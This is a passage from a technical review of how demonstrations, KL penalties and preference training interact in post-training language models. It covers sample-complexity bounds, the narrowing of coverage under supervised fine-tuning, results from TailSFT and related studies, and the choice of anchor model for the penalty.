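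Their main theorems concern tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per attempt. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an attempt is at most $H$. For a language model, the state would be the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action would be the next token, and an attempt would be a whole response.

### Why more demonstrations allow a heavier penalty

The clone $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the same add-one estimate that Wagenmaker and colleagues later mixed into their policies, so its KL divergence from the expert $\pi_E$ is always finite. After $n$ visits to a state, this divergence averages at most $(A-1)/(n+1)$ in that state. States with few visits have larger errors, but the expert seldom reaches them. Weighting each state by how often the expert reaches it, then adding over states and steps, gives

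$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})\big] \;\le\; \frac{HS(A-1)}{N+1}$$

Tiapkin and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, $SAH/N$ times logarithmic factors, that holds with high probability and not just on average. They also show that no estimator can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

This divergence is also what the expert would pay under a penalty toward the clone. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy, and suppose reinforcement learning finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose penalized reward is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ of the maximum. The expert's penalized reward can't exceed that maximum, so

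$$V(\pi_E) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}) \;\le\; V(\hat\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

The KL term on the right is never negative, so dropping its subtraction keeps the inequality true. If the expert falls short of the best possible reward $V_{\max}$ by $\varepsilon_E$, then

$$V_{\max} - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})$$

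A developer can keep the last term near ε by setting β to about ε divided by the divergence, which makes β on the order of $N\varepsilon/(SAH)$. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore lets the developer double the penalty.

### Why a heavier penalty needs fewer attempts

When a learner chooses between two actions without a penalty, the best policy always takes the better one. An error of $f$ in the estimated reward difference can make the learner choose the wrong action and lose up to $f$ in reward. With a penalty, the best policy is a mixture of the two actions, and a small error shifts the mixture only slightly. The penalized reward is nearly flat around its peak, so this shift lowers it by at most about $f^2/(8\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.001. The error after $n$ attempts is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the loss falls like $1/(\beta n)$, and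 about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ attempts are enough to reduce it to $\varepsilon$.

For the full problem, Tiapkin and colleagues use an algorithm called UCBVI-Ent+, which follows an optimistic estimate of the best policy. In most attempts it also picks one step at random and takes the action there whose value is most uncertain. It needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/(\beta\varepsilon)$ attempts, ignoring logarithms. Substituting the β that the demonstrations allow gives

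$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\beta\,\varepsilon} \quad\text{with}\quad \beta \approx \frac{N\varepsilon}{SAH} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{H^6S^3A^2}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

which is the rate in the paper. The algorithm's predecessor had a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any penalty, so demonstrations would not have improved it.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, determines how much a penalty can help in a related setting, where the learner may test any action in any state. With $K$ state-action pairs, the required number of samples is on the order of

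$$\frac{KH^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$$

and no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors unless ε is large. The penalty saves nothing until β exceeds ε, and after that it saves a factor of $\beta/\varepsilon$. If β is ε divided by the clone's divergence from the expert, the saving is one over that divergence. A divergence of 0.1 would save a factor of ten, while a divergence above 1 would save nothing.

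Liu's upper bound doesn't depend on the reference policy, so a penalty toward a random policy reduces sampling just as much. But that penalty also pulls the solution toward random behavior. To approach the unpenalized optimum, β must then be about $\varepsilon/(H\log A)$, which restores the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. Demonstrations help by providing a better reference policy, so that a heavy penalty pulls the solution less far from the optimum.

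### What the bounds give for a small task

Take a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, so the maximum reward is 5, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds give:

| Method | β | Further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-Ent+ with a random reference | 0.014 | 870 million |
| UCBVI-Ent+ with 1,000 demonstrations | 0.5 | 25 million |
| UCBVI-Ent+ with 10,000 demonstrations | 5 | 2.5 million |
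| UCBVI-Ent+ with 100,000 demonstrations | 50 | 250,000 |
| Standard method, no penalty or demonstrations | 0 | 500,000 |

Ten times as many demonstrations reduce the number of attempts needed tenfold. But the standard method's attempts grow much more slowly with the size of the task, so using demonstrations requires fewer attempts only when there are more than 50,000 of them. By the same kind of estimate, cloning alone reaches the target with around 500,000 demonstrations. Liu's smaller exponents suggest that a tighter analysis would lower the 50,000 threshold considerably.

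The omitted constants are large. With 1,000 demonstrations, the average divergence is at most 0.15. The high-probability bound, with its constants and logarithms included and a 5% chance of failure, is about 290, even though add-one smoothing can't produce a divergence above 35 in this task. The theory is therefore useful for estimating how the amount of data needed scales, but not for planning how much to collect.

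### When people compare attempts

In the preference version, the learner doesn't observe the rewards. As in standard RLHF, it fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of the clone's attempts, then optimizes that reward under the same KL penalty. The number of further attempts is again on the order of $H^6S^3A^2/(N\varepsilon^2)$.

Many earlier methods for fixed preference data needed pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. Here, the KL penalty does that work. The expert is close to the clone, and the penalty keeps the final policy close too, so both mostly behave in ways that the comparisons cover. For β of at least $H$, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall is at most

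$$3(\varepsilon_E+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}) + \frac{9}{H}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2 + (\beta+4H)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$ bounds the variance of the fitted reward's error over the clone's attempts.

More demonstrations don't reduce the number of human comparisons this result requires, which is on the order of $\zeta SA/\varepsilon$ for any $N$. The further attempts need no labels because the fitted reward scores them. The factor $\zeta$ reflects how little a choice reveals when one attempt is far better than the other, since people almost always choose the better one whether the gap is large or very large. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $H=5$, $\zeta$ is about 150, which means about 60,000 comparisons for the small task. That may be too low, since the paper's bound on the reward error contains $\zeta^2$, and substituting that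 bound into the inequality above gives about 9 million.

This pipeline also uses the demonstrations only to build the clone, although they contain information about the reward. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) proposes learning the reward and the policy together from demonstrations and preferences. It notes that in earlier robotics work, combining the two typically did much better than using either alone.

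Requiring β to be at least $H$ takes about $H^2SA/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, or 10,000 in the small task. It also keeps the final policy close to the clone. In text generation, the closed-form solution can then make a response at most about 2.7 times as likely as it is under the clone. The theorem therefore describes how preferences can correct a clone that is already good, and doesn't explain how they could make a very rare response common.

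With that many demonstrations, cloning alone may be enough. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the clone's reward is already within order ε of the best. If the expert's choices are partly random, the clone's guarantee is weaker, at about $\sqrt{SAH^3/N}$, or 0.71 in the small task, so preference training can still help. But if that expert is exactly optimal, another imitation method can reach the target without preferences. This leaves preference training able to help when the expert is both slightly suboptimal and partly random, which Tiapkin and colleagues consider the realistic case.

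### Mediocre experts and missing strategies

The guarantee compares the final policy with the expert, so the expert's shortfall $\varepsilon_E$ stays in the bound however many demonstrations there are. Suppose demonstrators write the good response B 99% of the time and the best response C 1% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 2, and the clone copies them exactly. A penalty weight of 0.1 would raise C's share to 99.6%. But the rule for β assumes that the expert is worth staying close to, and with one prompt, three kinds of response and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives a weight of about 10 after 300 demonstrations. C's share then rises only to 1.1%, and more demonstrations keep it even closer to 1%.

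A small control experiment in *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect. The researchers drew 10,000 actions from a distribution centered away from the best action and trained policies on them with three cloning penalties. Even the policy that came closest to the best action stopped between that action and the center of the data.

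An expert who uses only one of two equally good strategies causes a different problem. After 100 demonstrations of the first strategy, the add-one clone uses the second about 1% of the time. The reward guarantee still holds because the first strategy is good, but since the rewards are equal, the penalized optimum doesn't use the second more often. If people would prefer the second strategy, the comparisons will provide little evidence of that preference, because only about two in 100 pairs from the clone contain both strategies.

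### What carries over to language models

The bounds for tables of states are almost uninformative for text, because most partial responses in a dataset appear only once. Tiapkin and colleagues also prove a version for linear problems with $d$ features, which requires on the order of $H^6d^3/(N\varepsilon^2)$ attempts. This version assumes that the expert's log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalization. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives a theory of imitation without later feedback that makes an assumption about the structure of the environment instead of assuming that the expert belongs to a known class of policies.

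The inequality linking the penalty to the expert's divergence is more general, since it applies to any reference policy close to a good expert. But the divergence adds up over tokens. If a fine-tuned model's divergence from its demonstrators averages 0.01 per token, the total for a 500-token response is 5, and the argument does not guarantee any saving. A tenfold saving would require an average of about 0.0002 per token. Total divergence is a pessimistic measure, which Chen and colleagues' coverage profile avoids, so demonstrations may help much more than this argument can show.

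There is also a difference in what the learner has to find out. UCBVI-Ent+ uses its attempts to learn how the environment responds to actions. In ordinary text generation, the effect of adding a token is already known, and what the learner lacks is the reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a setting closer to this one, in which a learner chooses a whole response to each prompt and sees a noisy score. Their algorithm needs on the order of

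$$\frac{d_{\mathcal{R}}\log N_{\mathcal{R}}}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

scores, where $N_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures how much new responses can keep surprising the learner about the reward. The result doesn't assume that the reference model covers good responses. If β is again ε divided by the divergence from a good expert, the number of scores becomes proportional to that divergence over $\varepsilon^2$. In this setting, then, better cloning does save judgments. As Foster and colleagues showed, however, an algorithm that needs few judgments may still need a great deal of computation to find the responses it wants to test.

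Zhao and colleagues say their results extend readily to preferences. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove fast rates directly for comparisons. Their result allows cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL. But it requires the available responses to vary enough in all their features.

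### A bound on comparisons themselves

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound in which demonstrations do reduce the reward lost while people make comparisons. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first uses the demonstrations to build a set of policies around the clone that very probably contains the expert. The set's radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. BRIDGE then compares only policies inside the set, choosing pairs about which it is most uncertain. Over $T$ comparisons, its regret, meaning the total reward it loses relative to the best policy, is at most on the order of

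$$\sqrt{T\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{T}{N}\right)} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{T}{N\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert reaches a particular state and takes a particular action at any step.

With 10,000 comparisons, the first term is about 215 for 100 demonstrations, 83 for 10,000 and 10 for a million. The saving is modest until demonstrations outnumber comparisons. Beyond that point, the first term is a loss of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ per comparison. Tiapkin and colleagues' guarantee for cloning alone shrinks at the same rate when the expert's choices are partly random. The second term could be enormous for free-form text, because the expert may have only a tiny probability of writing any particular long response.

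In two discrete tasks and two simulated robot-control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning or preference learning alone. The theory assumes an optimal expert, and in the experiments worse demonstrations narrowed the search less. Macuglia and colleagues also cite a 2021 theorem by Tengyang Xie and colleagues that data from non-experts bring no statistical improvement when the learner can observe rewards during later training.

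## How the same training narrows the model

Training on demonstrations reduces the feedback needed later by concentrating the model's probability on what the demonstrators do. This makes other responses less likely, including some that may be good. Narrowing is this loss of probability on good responses that the demonstrations don't contain.

The SFT loss keeps falling as a demonstrated response becomes more probable, even after that response is easy to sample. In the invented example, a model that produces B 70% of the time will almost surely produce it within 16 draws. Raising B to 99.9% barely changes that chance, but it lowers the loss on each demonstration of B from 0.36 to 0.001. If every demonstration is a B, the loss is lowest when A and C have zero probability.

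What happens to C on the way depends on how the updates spread. Suppose the model has a separate score for each kind of response. Each small gradient step on a B raises B's score in proportion to one minus B's probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that kind's own probability. A starts with nearly all the probability, so its score falls much faster than C's. Following these steps from the base model gives:

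| Point in training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| B reaches 50% | 49.5% | 50% | 0.49% |
| B reaches 70% | 29.5% | 70% | 0.45% |
| B reaches 98.6% | 1.3% | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| B reaches 99.9% | 0.08% | 99.9% | 0.02% |

C becomes almost five times as likely before it starts falling, and drops below its starting probability only after B passes 98.6%. In this simple model, only training for too long causes narrowing. Responses in a real language model share parameters, so C can fall much sooner if training against A also weakens something that C needs. This is the case for the SFT model in the example, where C is down to 0.01% when B is only at 70%.

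### Forgetting and low entropy

Forgetting is a loss of ability on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations. For example, Bansal and colleagues saw scores on other subjects fall after SFT on mathematics. Narrowing affects prompts like those in the demonstrations, and it can happen while accuracy on those prompts rises.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, is a poor guide to narrowing. In the invented example, the base model almost always produces A, so SFT raises the entropy over the three kinds from 0.06 to 0.61 even though it makes C a tenth as likely. Conversely, a model that starts with 50% A, 40% B and 10% C and learns to avoid A might end with 80% B and 20% C. Its entropy falls by almost half, while both good kinds become twice as likely. Low entropy does harm when later training no longer samples anything new. This problem after SFT motivates POPE and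 PrefixRL, which use expert text to guide sampling.

### Rewarding confidence less

One remedy is to change the loss so that it depends on whether the demonstrated response turns up in $K$ draws. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) proposes such a loss, called direct coverage optimization. If $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated response, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^K\big)$$

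Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{K\,p\,(1-p)^{K-1}}{1-(1-p)^K}$$

With $K=16$, this weight is 93% for a response with probability 1%, 40% for one with probability 10%, and 2% for one with probability 30%. In the model with three separate scores, training on B would almost stop before C began to decline.

The formula works best when the response is a short final answer. A written solution of 500 tokens has a tiny probability as an exact string, even if the model solves the problem every time, so its weight stays near 100% and the loss behaves like ordinary SFT. The paper extends the method to step-by-step solutions and to searches for formal proofs, and reports better mathematical reasoning in both.

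### Skipping what the model has already learned

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *TailSFT* by measuring how far each loss has fallen. Before training, they record the loss of every demonstration under the initial model. At each step they compare it with the current loss, skip the demonstrations in the batch whose loss has dropped most, and train on the rest. Losses are averaged per token, so long responses are not treated differently. The rule skips a demonstration whose loss has fallen from 2.0 to 0.5 before one whose loss has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, even though 0.4 is lower. In the code experiments, they ranked eight demonstrations at a time and skipped up to four.

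They first tried the idea on a version of the graph task in which Chen and colleagues had seen coverage fall. Each graph has eight valid paths, and pretraining taught a small model to choose among them at random. During SFT, only one path per graph counted as correct. The graphs again fell into a larger and a smaller group with opposite rules, and after plain SFT the model followed the larger group's rule. This model had the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but drawing more samples did not improve its score.

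Skipping some demonstrations gave a much higher pass@8 than plain SFT, whether the researchers skipped those below a fixed loss, the lowest-loss share of each batch, or those that had improved most. The last rule, TailSFT, did slightly worse here than the two simpler ones. Every graph had the same room for improvement, from one chance in eight to certainty, so the starting loss gave no useful information. The researchers also chose each rule's setting by its final pass@8, which gave all three rules an advantage over plain SFT.

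### When the starting probabilities help

The starting loss matters when the base model already has sensible preferences among the good responses. Theorem 3.1 describes this case. Let $S$ be the set of good responses, and let the target be the base model $\pi_0$ with everything outside $S$ removed:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y\in S\}$$

The demonstrations come from this target. A fixed threshold stops training on a response once its probability reaches $\alpha$, while a relative threshold stops once it reaches $\beta\,\pi_0(y)$. The theorem states that the best relative threshold always covers the target at least as well as plain SFT or the best fixed threshold:

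$$\inf_\beta \mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{rel},\beta}) \;\le\; \min\Big\{\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}),\; \inf_\alpha \mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{fixed},\alpha})\Big\}$$

An example from the proof, with 1,000 demonstrations, shows where the advantage comes from. The base model gives half its probability to one bad response, 0.1% to each of 250 good responses, and the rest to 3,000 rarer good ones. In the target, each of the 250 has a probability of 0.2%, so it appears twice in the data on average. About 27% of them appear only once by chance, and plain SFT copies that frequency and gives them 0.1%. Suppose good coverage requires at least 0.15%. A relative threshold can raise every response in the data to slightly more than 1.5 times its starting probability, which lifts those that started at 0.1% above 0.15%. A fixed threshold has to set the same minimum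 for about 677 different responses, so that minimum can't exceed 1/677, or about 0.148%, which is too low.

The three methods preserve a good response that is missing from the data only if the base model already covers it. If the base model covers the whole target at budget $N$, the best relative threshold skips every demonstration and leaves the model unchanged. In the invented example, B and C together have a probability of 1.1% under the base model, so this happens for any budget of 91 or more. The theorem also doesn't include prompts, and it assumes that the developer can find the best threshold and that demonstrators write every kind of good response. It therefore doesn't apply to demonstrators who never write C.

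### Results with Olmo 3

For their main experiments, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on one mathematics dataset and, separately, on three code datasets. They tested each model on several benchmarks, for 18 comparisons in all. These are some of the pass@16 scores, in percent:

| Demonstrations | Benchmark | Base model | Plain SFT | TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
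| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | OMEGA-500 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| BigCode | HumanEval+ | 79.3 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| BigCode | CruxEval-O | 32.1 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Magicoder | CruxEval-I | 70.5 | 59.8 | 68.1 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | HumanEval+ | 79.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 |

Plain SFT lowered pass@16 in 11 of the 17 cases with a score for the base model, even though it raised pass@1 in 14 of the 15 code cases. The biggest drops, on CruxEval and AIME, are not clear examples of narrowing. Some of the loss on CruxEval is probably forgetting, because the code demonstrations are mostly about writing programs, while CruxEval tests predicting a given program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. On AIME, pass@1 fell along with pass@16. On the program-writing benchmarks, pass@16 fell by only 0.5 to 2.6 points after SFT on BigCode or Magicoder,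 while pass@1 rose by 5 to 19.

TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than plain SFT in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gain was 16.8 points on CruxEval-O after training on BigCode, where pass@1 also rose from 4.2% to 13.2%. In mathematics, TailSFT gained 3.1 points on AIME and 2.7 on the hardest MATH problems, but nothing on OMEGA-500. After training on OpenCodeInstruct, it scored lower than plain SFT by 2.7 points on HumanEval+ and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench.

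Some of the gain on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, comes from gentler training. For BigCode and Magicoder, the main comparison there sets plain SFT at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ against TailSFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The scores for plain SFT at each rate are:

| Learning rate | BigCode pass@1 | BigCode pass@16 | Magicoder pass@1 | Magicoder pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.8 | 75.9 | 36.8 | 75.9 |
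| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.5 | 79.5 | 53.1 | 80.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 52.6 | 76.7 | 55.0 | 75.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 53.0 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 75.3 |

The TailSFT models in the main comparison reached 78.8% and 78.7%. At the same learning rate, skipping examples therefore added 2.1 points for BigCode and 3.5 for Magicoder, but plain SFT at the lowest rate scored higher than either TailSFT model. Its pass@1 was lower than TailSFT's, by 3.9 points for BigCode and 1.5 for Magicoder.

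The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO from both kinds of checkpoint, with four samples per prompt. Pass@1 was higher from the TailSFT checkpoint in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the code runs, TailSFT was behind before reinforcement learning and ahead afterward. After BigCode, it scored 51.4% against 53.0% before reinforcement learning and 73.5% against 69.6% afterward. That 3.9-point lead includes the effect of the difference in learning rates, as does the 2.7-point lead after Magicoder. In the three comparisons without this difference, TailSFT led by 1.2, 1.6 and 2.6 points, which is still good evidence that coverage before reinforcement learning affects accuracy after it.

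### Predicting when skipping will help

*TailSFT* also gives a diagnostic, the coverage ratio, that needs only the base model and one plain SFT run. It uses problems that the base model solves in some batches of 16 draws but not all. For each problem, the developer uses the single-draw success rate to estimate the chance of success in 16 draws, before and after SFT. The ratio is the sum of the decreases in this chance divided by the sum of the increases.

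Suppose SFT lowers the success rate on one problem from 10% to 2% and raises it on another from 5% to 50%. Average accuracy more than triples. But the chance of at least one success in 16 draws falls from 81% to 28% on the first problem and rises from 56% to almost 100% on the second, so the ratio of coverage lost to coverage gained is 1.2.

The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 comparisons. TailSFT improved coverage of these problems in 10 of those 11 and left it about the same in the other. It also helped in several cases with a ratio below 1, so a low ratio does not rule out a benefit. TailSFT did worst for OpenCodeInstruct on HumanEval+, where the ratio was 0.23. The rule has not yet been tested on data other than the 18 comparisons used to present it.

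### When SFT adds more solutions than it removes

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They drew 256 responses per problem from released models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics, and grouped responses that shared much of their text. Models fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1 produced more groups of correct responses than their base models did. Reinforcement learning mainly removed groups of incorrect responses, along with some correct ones.

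These results don't rule out narrowing, because the number of correct groups can rise even if the base model's own solutions disappear. The count also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 10 times in 256 draws can have at most 10 correct groups, while one that is right 150 times can have many more without using more varied methods. Grouping by shared text may also put two long solutions in different groups when they express the same idea in different words.

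The base model's coverage explains part of the difference between the two studies. DeepSeek-R1 was much stronger than the small models it taught, and many of the competition problems were hard for them, so they could gain many correct solutions and had few to lose. AMC 2023 is an easier competition, and the 7-billion-parameter base model nearly caught up on it given enough draws. On that competition, a model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning had fewer correct groups than the base model, though the loss may come from either stage. High starting coverage doesn't always lead to a loss, since in the Olmo results SFT on OpenCodeInstruct raised pass@16 on HumanEval+ from 79% to 86%.

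Matsutani and colleagues did not control for the training data. DeepSeek's data contained several responses per problem, which could have produced the variety. To check this, they fine-tuned the smallest model on a separate dataset with one response per problem and found the same pattern. Training on a single solution per problem therefore does not always reduce the number of solutions a model can find.

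### One solution per problem or several

A theorem by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, suggests why one solution per problem is still risky. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy and then writes an answer. If SFT runs to convergence, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support among the demonstrations, with demonstrations for similar problems counting more. Suppose the demonstrations solve six of ten equally similar training problems by algebra and the other four by exhaustive search. The model then never uses search on a new problem of the same kind. Under reinforcement learning, every strategy that would solve a training problem counts, including those that no demonstrator chose.

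The theorem covers training with one demonstration per problem. If the training data instead includes one solution by algebra and one by search for the same problem, the loss on that problem is lowest when the model uses each method half the time, so further training does not push it to drop either. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' finding that training on many solutions per problem helps.

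Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested variety in the solutions more directly in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*. They rewrote solutions with rules that preserve their meaning, such as replacing $a(b+c)$ with $ab+ac$, checked the results with a solver and turned them back into prose. They compared models fine-tuned on these solutions with models fine-tuned on the original solutions, on paraphrases by another language model, or on correct solutions that a fine-tuned model had generated itself. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning.

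The rewritten solutions gave the highest final accuracy for all three models on both datasets, though sometimes only narrowly. On GSM8K, they beat the next-best method by less than 0.1 points for two Qwen models and by 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. On FOLIO, a logic benchmark, they led by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Scores before reinforcement learning can be misleading. For Llama on GSM8K, paraphrases led the rewritten solutions by 4.4 points after SFT but trailed them by 1.2 after reinforcement learning.

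Methods that produced more varied reasoning after SFT tended to reach higher accuracy after reinforcement learning (average rank correlation 0.77). However, each correlation compares only four methods, and the diversity score can be misleading. One model got by far the highest diversity score on FOLIO because it switched between bare answers and long restatements of the question. Another, fine-tuned on answers without reasoning, had almost no diversity but came second in accuracy after reinforcement learning. More solutions per problem did not always help. In a test on GSM8K, final accuracy was 74.2% with up to 3 solutions per problem, 75.1% with up to 5, 74.4% with up to 10 and 73.1% with up to 20.

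Larger datasets can help by including rare methods. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with one, two, four or eight responses per problem. Another language model labeled the method in each response and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Models trained on more responses used the rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics and solved more questions with them. This is evidence about transfer to other subjects. The researchers did not measure pass@k before a later round of reinforcement learning.

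### How long to train

More passes over the same demonstrations make other outputs less likely. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a test of this with an agent that clicks through simulated screens to reach a target page. The icons had random names, so the agent could not rely on prior knowledge. GPT-4o reached the target on 1.7% of first attempts. SFT had to teach the icons and the connections between screens, so some demonstrations were clearly necessary.

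The researchers ran SFT for one to five passes and then started reinforcement learning from each resulting model. The model trained for one pass began with a lower reward but learned faster and ended with the highest. They attribute this to the greater variety of responses it still tried. They show only reward curves, so the size of the advantage on new tasks is unclear. The learning-rate results for Olmo on MBPP+ point the same way. With the same demonstrations, SFT left pass@16 above the base model's at the lowest learning rate and slightly below it at the highest.

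A developer who stops SFT when the model's score peaks may therefore stop too late. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved faster during SFT on the shortest examples than on randomly chosen ones, but high scores after SFT did not reliably predict results after reinforcement learning on MATH. According to Malladi and colleagues, the same study found that loss on held-out examples and pass@k at large $k$ were better predictors. Pass@k is the safer of the two because Chen and colleagues found that loss can improve while coverage gets worse.

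### How far the teacher is from the student

Demonstrations from a stronger model are useful for coverage because they can contain solutions that the student would almost never produce, but they also force larger changes in the student. Hou and colleagues trained a student on one solution per problem, either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from a version of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The two datasets led to similar mathematics scores. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the student scored 9.2% before training, 19.4% after training on the reinforcement-learning version's solutions, and 1.1% after training on Qwen3-14B's. Questions on the test have up to ten options, so 1.1% is much worse than guessing, probably partly because some answers were in a form the scorer could not parse.

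Mixing the two sources worked better than using either alone. With one response per problem, a mix of 70% from the student's relative and 30% from Qwen3-14B gave the best average outside mathematics. With about 138,000 responses, as many as reinforcement learning had used, a 90/10 mix was best and outperformed reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of those responses had wrong final answers, though the researchers suggest that some intermediate steps were still worth learning. Producing most of this data required a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the method does not avoid that stage.

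Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect of distance. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every benchmark outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's closer match with its teacher. But Gemma, unlike Qwen, had already had instruction training, so it also had more abilities to lose. Both experiments measure forgetting, so how far they support the idea that distance causes narrowing depends on how far forgetting and narrowing result from the same large changes to the model.

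### Chat models trained on preferences

All of these experiments use answers that a program can check, so they don't show how much narrowing matters when people judge the responses. InstructGPT gives an indirect hint, because Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from a lightly trained SFT model. That would make sense if longer SFT had narrowed the model, but they did not measure the model's coverage.

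Narrowing could also make human comparisons less informative, because labelers would see fewer pairs with two different kinds of response. In the model with three separate scores, such pairs fall from 42% of the total when B is at 70% to 0.2% when B is at 99.9%. At 0.2%, about 20 of 10,000 comparisons would be between different kinds, and a reward model could learn only about differences within a kind from the other 9,980.

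## Choosing the anchor and when to move it

A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, including any narrowing that happened during SFT. The closed-form solution shows how much this can cost. With a penalty weight of 0.25 in the invented example, it multiplies the reference model's probability for A by 1, for B by about 55 and for C by about 2,981 before rescaling:

| Anchor | A | B | C | Expected reward |
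|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.9% | 12.1% | 66.0% | 1.44 |
| SFT model | 0.8% | 98.5% | 0.8% | 1.00 |

C's reward is 1 higher than B's, so the solution multiplies the odds of C against B by $\exp(1/0.25)$, or about 55. This makes C more likely than B if the anchor is the base model, where the odds are 1 to 10, but C stays rare if the anchor is the SFT model, where they are 1 to 7,000.

As before, a heavier penalty favors the SFT model, and the two anchors break even at a weight of about 0.29.

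### Anchors that are too narrow or too confident

Developers often shrink a model by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and then run preference optimization on the small model. Cha and Cho, in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that this order is a mistake because distillation tends to drop rare behaviors. The small model then seldom samples them, and the penalty for departing from the anchor discourages them even when they appear. In a synthetic task and in experiments with the SmolLM2 language models, optimizing before distilling gave better results. These comparisons change both the starting model and the anchor, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from the penalty.

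Robot control provides cleaner evidence about the anchor. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied cloned policies that predict an average action $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each state. Far from the demonstrations, where the clone knows least, its predicted variance fell close to zero. The penalty for taking a different action $a$ includes a term of about

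$$\frac{(a-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

so an action 0.5 away from the clone's average costs 12.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 125 when it is 0.001. The robot therefore pays the most for ignoring the clone in some of the states where the clone's advice is worst.

To test this, the researchers gave several anchors the same average actions and changed only their variances. On a simulated door-opening task, the average actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. The trained policy never got above 20% with variances from neural networks, and it eventually deteriorated. It reached nearly 100% with variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data. The neural networks' variances already had a floor of about 0.01, so a floor alone does not prevent this failure.

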